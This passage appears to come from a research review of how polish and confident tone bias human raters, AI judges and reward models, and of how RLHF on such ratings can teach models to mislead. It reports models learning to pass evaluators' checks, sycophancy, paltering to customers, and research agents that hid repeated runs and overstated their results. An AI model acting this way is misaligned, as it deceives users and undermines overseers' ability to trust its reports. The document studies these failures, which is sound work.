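| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 40 |

Four of the five models chose the formatted version more often than the two people did. Llama's preference was stronger than it looks from its 73 per cent, because it called most of the other pairs a tie and chose the plain version only about once. GPT-4o chose the formatted version about as often as the people did.

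The human sample was only two people, one of whom was Soumik. Together they chose the formatted version 34 times out of 60. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with either no preference or a clear preference for formatting. Even that margin describes these two people better than people in general. They agreed on only 53 per cent of the pairs, barely more than expected by chance. A third volunteer chose the first answer all 30 times, and Soumik left those responses out.

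The models' preference for formatting may also be partly reasonable because, as Soumik acknowledges, headings and lists may make technical answers easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose the formatted version for questions about mathematics and reasoning, but for creative writing, Claude showed no preference and Gemini only a mild one. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

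A much larger human sample also suggests that AI judges favour polish more than people do, though by a smaller margin. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had 15 trained annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and checked facts when necessary. Twelve AI judges then compared the same pairs. People preferred the longer answer in 60.2 per cent of comparisons and the AI judges in 64.9 per cent. On overall quality, both groups chose the longer answer about equally often when the lengths were similar, but when one answer was at least twice as long, the AI judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

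This comparison is limited because the longer answers also had different content, so some of the preference for them may have been justified. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure how often people would disagree. The gap between people and AI judges also varied by language, and in Hindi people favoured long answers slightly more than the AI judges did.

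Using several AI judges may not help much, because they tend to share preferences. The five best judges in this study agreed with each other more than with the human annotators, and a majority vote among them was no more accurate than the best single judge. *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions.

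### Confident papers and AI reviewers

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a confident tone also sways AI systems that review scientific papers. The experiment used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a hedged version of each paper, with strict instructions not to change the scientific content. Six AI models then reviewed the versions separately and scored each out of 10.

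All six models gave the higher score to the confident version more often than to the hedged one. The imbalance was greatest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40 per cent of papers and the hedged version higher for 6 per cent, with ties for the rest. It would have accepted 21 per cent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 per cent only in the hedged version. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the smallest imbalance, at 36 per cent against 27. The average differences in score were modest, from about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.8 for GLM4.7, an open-weight Chinese model. A model's scores for the same paper also vary between reviews, typically by about half a point and sometimes by more than one, so a difference on a single paper means little. Over 504 papers, though, chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance for any of the six.

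Smooth, idiomatic English mattered much less. Macharla Vasu and colleagues made another pair of grammatically correct versions, one with features typical of native writers and one with features typical of non-native writers. None of the six models significantly preferred either version. When the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to style, all three favoured the native version, so they could evidently tell the difference.

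Much of the effect of tone seems to be a penalty for hedging rather than a reward for boldness. The original papers averaged 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the hedged versions were much further from normal writing. All six models scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores also fell in all three models they tested this way. Removing emphatic words generally had less effect.

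Some of that penalty may be justified, because hedging can change what a paper claims. In one published example, the confident version describes a method as "preserving" a paper's content, and the hedged version describes it as "seeking to preserve" that content. A careful reviewer could reasonably read the second as a weaker claim. The researchers' checks suggest the scientific content stayed largely the same, but the hedged versions did worst on the check for factual consistency.

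No human reviewers read the rewritten papers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less affected. The researchers compared the models' scores for the original papers with those of ICLR's human reviewers. On their measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human reviewers more closely than those reviewers agreed with each other, and it also had the most lopsided preference for confident writing.

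## What happens when models are trained on style-biased ratings

A vote for the longer of two equally good answers has only a small effect on a leaderboard, but it can do more harm as training data, because training pushes a model towards whatever its raters reward. If raters slightly favour a confident tone, for example, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, so it comes to sound more confident whether or not it gets more facts right. The next raters see errors stated more confidently than before. If they miss more of them, their labels will be worse than the earlier ones, and a reward model trained on those labels will favour confidence even more.

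Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time and over a single round of training. The search for high scores is the easiest step to analyze theoretically.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. Suppose the reward $R$ depends on an answer's quality $q$ and its polish $p$:

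$$R = q + 0.5\,p$$

Quality and polish vary independently in this example, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and polish has a standard deviation of 3, on the assumption that a model can vary its style more easily than its correctness. The variance of the reward is then

$$1^2 + 0.5^2 \times 3^2 = 1 + 2.25 = 3.25$$

so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{3.25} \approx 1.80$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winning answer a reward of about $1.77 \times 1.80 \approx 3.18$. Quality accounts for 1 of the 3.25 units of variance and polish for the other 2.25, and the winner's lead divides in the same proportions:

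$$\text{gain in quality} = 3.18 \times \frac{1}{3.25} \approx 0.98$$

$$\text{gain in polish} = \frac{1}{0.5} \times 3.18 \times \frac{2.25}{3.25} \approx 4.4$$

If polish did not affect the ratings, the top-rated answer would be the best of the 16, with an average quality gain of 1.77. The bias therefore eliminates about 45 per cent of the possible improvement. To recover that loss with the bias still present, the model would have to write roughly 800 answers instead of 16.

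Selection helps even with a biased reward, because the chosen answer is usually still better than average. But about 13 per cent of the winners are below average in quality, and these are unusually polished, since an answer that is one unit worse in quality needs two more units of polish to get the same score. Without the bias, a below-average answer would win only if all 16 answers were below average, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts.

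These results depend on invented numbers. If polish varied only as much as quality, the quality gain would be 1.58 and the polish gain 0.79. The results also assume that polish and quality are independent. If more polished answers tended to be lower in quality, with a correlation below about −0.67, picking the highest-scoring answer would give worse answers than picking one at random.

Real reward models produce the same kind of drift in formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes best-of-n sampling with a small Llama 3 model and four reward models. With all four, the share of chosen answers containing bold text or lists grew as the number of candidates increased, and it typically grew more with reward models the researchers had deliberately trained on format-biased data. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), language models trained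 on an ordinary reward model's preferences wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraphs. Training with a reward model corrected for these biases largely prevented the change.

### When training amplifies a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of drift happens. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main formula applies to any trait of an answer, including polish. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, let $r$ be its reward, and let $\beta$ be how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In an idealised version of RLHF, the share of answers with the trait changes by

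$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,\; e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the answers that the model gave before training. The denominator is always positive, so the trait spreads exactly when it goes together with high (exponentiated) reward. A similar result holds for best-of-n sampling. The change also depends on how much the trait varied to begin with. A model that almost never uses headings, or almost always does, has little room to change.

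With gentle training, the trait spreads if answers that have it get a higher average reward than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in reward back to the raters. They find that the trait may not earn a higher average reward even if raters prefer it in most comparisons, because strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences.

For example, suppose nine in ten polished answers beat a plain answer 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth contains an obvious howler and wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters choose the polished answer in 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But the reward model works in log-odds, and the average log-odds are slightly negative:

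$$0.9 \times \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.1 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.36 - 0.46 = -0.1$$

Very gentle training would therefore make polish slightly rarer, while harder training would make it more common. At $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is 1.35 for the polished answers and 1 for the plain ones, so if half the answers were polished before training, about 57 per cent would be afterwards. Training removes polished answers with glaring errors, which raters rate very low, and keeps the other polished answers, including any with errors that raters didn't notice.

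Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling grew, sycophancy became more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

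They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its level before training. They prove that this changes the outcome of training as little as possible, but they didn't test it. Developers would need a reliable detector of agreement and would have to know which of the users' beliefs are false. A detector for polish would be easy to build, since a program can count headings and words, but knowing which answers are wrong would be hard. Without that knowledge, the penalty would also discount useful polish, as style control can.

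### How far reward models depart from people's preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models exactly reproduce people's taste for polish, using five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of it, for instance by padding a concise answer or turning a sentence into a numbered list. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature, and the study compared the two rewrites. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a difference in score.

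They made 100 such pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Four open reward models and three AI judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, evaluated the same answers. Overall, the models favoured the version with more of the feature in more than 60 per cent of cases, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent.

The reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness. They favoured answers with these features much more than people did, and disagreed with the majority more than half the time. They disagreed least on lists, about 15 per cent of the time, because people liked lists too. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12 on average) but positively with the reward model's (+0.36).

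Noise in the human judgements probably accounts for part of the 39.4 per cent. If people split 55 to 45 on a pair, the majority among three judges will pick the less popular option about 43 per cent of the time, and even a perfect model of people's tastes would be marked wrong in those cases. The opposite signs of the two correlations are harder to explain by noise.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, human raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. Even a preference this slight can have a large effect, because training favours the answer that scores higher. If two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model that has learned the preference correctly will score the one with jargon slightly higher every time, and best-of-n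 sampling will always choose it.

### Wen and colleagues' test with human evaluators

These studies show that reward models favour certain styles, but that bias doesn't necessarily fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They chose two tasks with answers they could check. In the reading task, the model got a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

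The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, both small and now several generations old. They tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of answers to reading questions and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. A pilot study had suggested that this was a fair imitation of human evaluators, who mostly ran two or three simple tests of their own.

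Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

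| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Evaluators approved more answers after training in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain their increase. In the worst case, the evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the answers, which is worse than chance.

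The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and tested them slightly more. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setup. The programming result is the least certain, because it came from only ten evaluators and the increase in their error rates was barely significant ($p = 0.049$).

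In the reading task, the trained model's answers looked better supported. Wen and colleagues found that both versions of the model made up evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of the statistics it contained. This fits the idea that polish hides errors, although the researchers didn't vary or measure polish.

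The programs changed in the opposite direction. After training, the incorrect ones were less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code fell back on their own simple tests, which the model had effectively learned to pass. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its cleaner layout made the error easy to find. Polish can't fully explain the higher false positive rates, since a neater program would have made the evaluators' job easier. In both tasks, training made the models better at passing the kind of check that evaluators had time for.

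Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. This comparison covered 160 of the original 250 questions. The results suggest that the problem was what the original rewards measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

### A challenge to the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and concluded that flaws in the setup may explain much of the result. In the reading task, the reward models scored a question, two possible answers and an argument, but were not given the passage, so they couldn't check whether the argument was true. The code also cut the language model's copy of the passage to a few hundred tokens, which removed most of it. By GPT-4o's assessment,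 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Training under these conditions could still teach the model to sound right, though it could hardly teach it to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues got the same pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy with the original code. Their trained models each gave a single letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training with the general reward model. When they kept the new model but shortened the passages again, it learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result.

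The replication covered only one of the three setups, and no people judged the new model's answers. The main question is still open because nobody has measured the false positive rate under the corrected conditions. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing. Even if its wrong answers fell from 51 in a hundred to 28, people might accept a larger share of the 28.

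The criticism of the programming task is milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, which would also help explain why the programs became less readable. But most of the descriptions were intact, and human evaluators could run the programs, so these flaws seem less likely to account for most of the effect.

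Wen's team replied to Chandna and colleagues that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Such limits are reasonable to study, since a rater with three minutes can't read a long article. But the paper didn't mention these restrictions and presented the setup as standard. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

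The reading results are therefore best understood as a study of raters who judge an argument without looking at its source. How common such raters are matters more than whether the missing passage is a bug. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced only by checking, and that preference training tends to skip this expensive step.

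### Satisfied customers and bad advice

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant whose customers couldn't check what it told them. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for whether it is true. In each scenario, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with a certain resolution. The assistant was told that the product had the feature, that it didn't, or neither.

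The researchers compared a small Llama 3 model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the model had no information about a feature, the share of answers claiming the feature was present rose from 20.9 per cent before training to 84.5 per cent afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. Correct claims also rose, from 87.5 to 97.8 per cent, because positive answers became more common overall. The test had equal numbers of the three kinds of case, so a positive answer was right 73 per cent of the time before training and only 39 per cent afterwards.

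Training apparently hadn't made the model less able to tell what was true. Liang and colleagues compared its claims with the probability it gave each statement in a multiple-choice format. After training, its claims matched those probabilities much less closely. Meanwhile, the share of its replies that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent.

An AI judge also looked for four kinds of misleading language, and all four became more common in the shopping scenarios:

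- empty rhetoric, meaning fluent text with no substance (up 39.8 per cent)
- weasel words, such as "many experts say" (up 26.8 per cent)
- paltering, or using true statements to mislead (up 57.8 per cent)
- claims without evidence (up 55.6 per cent)

The increases were much smaller, at roughly 4 to 10 per cent, on two sets of questions outside the shopping scenarios. The judge's labels matched the majority of human annotators 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But the annotators agreed poorly with one another, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of change. The evidence on feature claims is stronger because the researchers knew which features each product had.

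Empty rhetoric is the closest of the four to polish, and it had no significant effect on how well customers' purchases turned out. Paltering, or giving a selective account of the facts, did the most damage after training. It lowered the value of a purchase by 0.89 points, compared with 0.49 before training, on a scale where a good purchase is worth up to 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If these estimates are right, paltering is the main danger to buyers, and empty rhetoric is mostly harmless.

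Like the disputed reading task, this experiment used feedback from a rater that couldn't see the truth. The trained models came from the same group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), in which the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, rather than people, played the customers and chose the interactions it preferred. Satisfaction rose steadily during that training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Collecting the feedback after the customer had seen how the purchase turned out greatly reduced the problem. Real customers might be more suspicious than a simulated one, especially after a bad purchase.

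### Repairing a biased reward model

If a reward model has learned to favour a style, developers can try to retrain it on examples in which the answer with that style is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs from the original training data in which neither answer had the style. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, for example by adding jargon, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. They then continued training the reward models on a mix of these altered pairs and ordinary Chatbot Arena examples.

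The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured each feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed, so the fix doesn't seem to have made the models much worse in other ways.

The average covers large differences between the features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length, which had by far the largest weight of the style features in LMSYS's analysis of votes. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, so the extra training moved the models further from people's preferences. Developers should therefore measure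 those preferences before deciding which features to train against.

The method also works only on features that someone has thought to list. The five features listed didn't include a confident tone, which made crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment less likely to notice factual errors.

### What the repair can't fix

The repair assumes that people originally chose the better answer. Suppose a rater compares two plain answers about the price that rises and then falls by 20 per cent. One says flatly that the price ends up where it started, and the other says hesitantly that it ends up a little lower. The rater picks the first because it sounds sure. The repair might then rewrite the second answer as a tidy list and mark it as the loser. The reward model learns from this pair that lists don't make an answer better, as intended, but it also gets another example in which the wrong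 answer is preferred to the right one.

Removing the influence of style from ratings leaves the raters' opinion of the content. If the raters missed an error, adjusting for length or formatting can't make their ratings reflect it. The test of the repair has the same limitation because it measures agreement with human majorities. A reward model that learned to detect errors most people miss would score worse on that test.

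More data would help if raters' mistakes were random, since mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but mistakes caused by polish mostly go in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in a particular direction. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their data concern judgements of harm rather than polish, but they show that collecting more ratings of the same kind won't necessarily correct the labels.

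Asking raters to confirm their choices may not reveal the mistakes either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and 91 per cent of the swaps went undetected. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The models tolerated a fair number of mistakes, since between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted to halve the strength of the reward signal. But their score on the standard test, which measures how often a reward model picks the preferred answer of a pair, hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test could lose half of the signal without noticing.

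## Red-teamers and expert reviewers

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Red-teamers and expert reviewers often have longer, and they start out suspecting that something is wrong. A red-teamer chooses what to ask and can keep questioning a model over many turns, while an expert reviewer knows the subject. Both often have to judge how serious a fault is, whereas a rater comparing two answers only has to pick the better one.

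### What looking for faults should change

Red-teamers and expert reviewers should be less likely to withhold criticism just because the work looks finished, since objecting is their job and nobody will think them rude for it.

Processing fluency is harder to escape. The Moses question showed that people can miss the error even if they know the story and have been warned. Suspicion and knowledge may therefore help little unless the reviewer also checks each claim separately. The halo effect could also persist, because it can influence how serious a fault seems. A reviewer might treat a wrong drug dose as a slip in a tidy, considerate answer but as a sign of danger in a rambling one.

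Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that an annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. A red-teaming project can cover medicine, software and politics, so its testers will lack expertise in much of what they read.

Red-teamers may also want their attempts to succeed. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic project, they rated their own success at getting a model to say something bad. After a long conversation trying to do this, a red-teamer may be inclined to count a borderline answer as a success.

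### Two ways to misjudge harm

A polite, well-organized answer can hide harmful or wrong content. A chatbot asked about a child's fever might offer sympathy, clear headings, a reminder to see a doctor, and a medicine dose that is far too high. A reviewer who judges the answer by its tone will miss the dosing error.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which describes a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, contains a hint of this error. Testers tried to get a chatbot to produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups, and annotators from inside and outside each group judged the conversations. Outsiders seemed more likely to mention a refusal or disclaimer when they cleared a conversation. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which can sound polite. But outsiders also seemed more likely to object when the model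 failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, so they weren't simply more lenient. These impressions come from reading a sample of the annotators' comments. A disclaimer is also part of an answer's content, so giving it some weight isn't necessarily a mistake.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error and judge a useless answer dangerous because it looks alarming. Technical terms, exact quantities and numbered steps can make a reply look like working instructions even if the steps wouldn't work. Reviewers usually can't test them safely, so those without specialist knowledge have little to judge by except appearance.

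Whether this is an error depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Wan and colleagues distinguish between a model's compliance with a harmful request and the harm its answer could cause. In their own labelling, they counted steps towards weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm. Counting useless steps makes sense if the aim is to learn whether a model refuses, because a more capable model might supply steps that work. But the total is misleading if readers take it as a measure of danger. Readers of many studies have to guess what was measured. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

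Only 13 of the 76 papers used human annotators. Most relied on automated evaluators, which can also misjudge a response because of its topic or wording. Wan and colleagues ran eight of these evaluators on 1,040 responses from two older Llama models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that human annotators had cleared, and 32 of those appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A simple search for refusal phrases counts any answer without one as a successful attack, including an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car.

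### How far reviewers agree about harm

In the Anthropic project, reviewers re-rated the success of 1,000 of the attacks on a five-point scale, and their agreement was low. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the eight automated evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 responses that a human labeled harmful. A single researcher assigned all the human labels, so some may be wrong.

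STAR tries to improve both the testing and the judging. Each tester gets a structured assignment that specifies, among other things, which safety rule to test, how hard to push and sometimes which group to target. Weidinger and colleagues argue that testers who choose freely tend towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially when a project rewards failures that are easy to identify. Assignments should therefore help with faults that polish hides, by sending testers to areas where failures are less obvious, but they can't make testers better at recognising a failure.

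Two annotators rate each conversation on a four-point scale, from definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and write down their reasons. If their ratings differ by two or more points, a third person reads the conversation and both sets of reasons, then adds another rating. Where relevant, the annotators are medical professionals, fact-checkers or members of the targeted group. Group membership made a modest difference for hate speech, where members judged the rule broken in 50 per cent of cases and non-members in 41 per cent. The difference for stereotypes was not significant.

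Even with these precautions, agreement over 8,360 conversations was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Weidinger and colleagues consider this reasonable and in line with earlier work. Much of the disagreement they describe concerned the rules themselves, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes breaks a rule against stereotyping, which people can disagree about however the story is written.

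Individual reviewers can also be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. When two requests had nearly the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of comparisons. One annotator rated two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, giving 100 to the one that mentioned ignoring alarms and 0 to the one that mentioned maximising power output.

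The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, which is why removing the most inconsistent ones changed so many majority verdicts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. An annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not the ratings are sensible, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves the resulting reward models.

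Reviewers may disagree because the rules are vague, their values differ or they are tired, so unreliable labels alone do not show that polish affects ratings. The reactor example comes closer to showing this, because a change in wording changed the rating while the meaning stayed much the same. But the annotators were judging requests rather than answers, and nobody had varied how polished the requests were.

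Good agreement wouldn't rule out an effect of polish either. Suppose two reviewers independently judge a harmful answer, and each has a probability $m$ of wrongly clearing it. They agree with probability

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

If two reviewers independently check a faulty answer and each misses the fault with probability $m$, they agree half the time when $m$ is 0.5. If a more courteous answer raises $m$ to 0.9, they agree 82 per cent of the time, nearly always because both missed the fault. An arbitrator who sees only disagreements would then see 18 per cent of these answers instead of 50 per cent. Arbitration therefore helps most when only one reviewer misses the fault, and is least useful when polish misleads almost everyone.

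### What experts found in AI-written research

Research papers written by AI agents are a useful case because experts can compare a finished-looking document with the work behind it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-made method that neither model had seen.

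Both write-ups overstated the results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even for a method that does nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The researchers discovered the purpose of the reruns in the transcripts, where Fable 5 had described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

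Other checks weakened the claims further. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements outside the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both write-ups also described their methods as more original than they were, although the agents' recorded reasoning showed that they had built on existing work. Someone reading the write-ups quickly would have seen detailed descriptions of new methods and few outright falsehoods.

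In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used reviewers who had already spent months on the questions given to an AI agent. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agent's two papers as if for a conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

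The reviewers objected mainly to the papers' design and reasoning. In one paper, the agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied and used a measure that might be circular. In the other, it had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. To find these problems, a reviewer has to ask how the agent chose its examples and what its failed attempts prove, because checking the calculations wouldn't reveal them.

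The AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same problems as the experts, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents treated all the problems as similarly important and responded by adding caveats. Much of the experts' advantage came from recognising which faults ruined the paper.

The two papers do not show polish misleading experts. Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents to make their writing more accessible, yet one reviewer called the result "dense and heavily hedged" and gave it 1 out of 4 for clarity. The reviewers may also have been harsher because they knew an AI system had written the papers and because they had their own solutions in mind.

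A larger set of reviews, in *FARS* (2026), suggests that experts can separate presentation from substance. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 AI-written papers, with access to the code, logs and raw data. On four-point scales, the papers averaged 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. The reviewers' overall ratings correlated more strongly with contribution (0.74) than with presentation (0.45). The correlation with presentation could still partly reflect a halo effect, or good research may be easier to present well.

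The reviewers flagged integrity problems, such as unverifiable results or invented citations, in 39 of the 140 papers. These flags appeared in 43.5 per cent of the reviews with the lowest overall rating, but in only 2 per cent of those with a rating high enough for acceptance. We should expect some difference, because fabricated results deserve a low rating. But reviewers may also have checked the code less thoroughly once a paper had made a good impression, and we can't tell from the ratings how much of the difference that explains.

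Access to the underlying work seems to make judgements of AI-written research much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues in which judgements based on the manuscript alone were 53.7 per cent accurate, compared with 81.5 per cent when records of the work were available. The set of cases was balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time.

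Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, inspected 117 AI-written papers together with their code and logs. The reported results didn't match the underlying files in 5 per cent of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31 per cent by Claude Code and 77 per cent by Kimi Code, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human conference submissions (5.42). Reviewers who know the subject may find a number suspicious, but they need the files to establish that the agent never obtained it.

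### Whether polish makes red-teamers probe less

None of these studies varied the polish of a model's answers and measured how deeply red-teamers probed. The claim that polish makes them probe less is an inference from experiments with crowdworkers, students and time-limited evaluators. It is plausible, because a tester who gets a courteous refusal may decide that the model is safe and move on. But a smooth answer could make an experienced tester suspicious. An alarming answer might also lead a tester to stop probing early, since a tester who seems to have succeeded has little reason to check whether the content would work.

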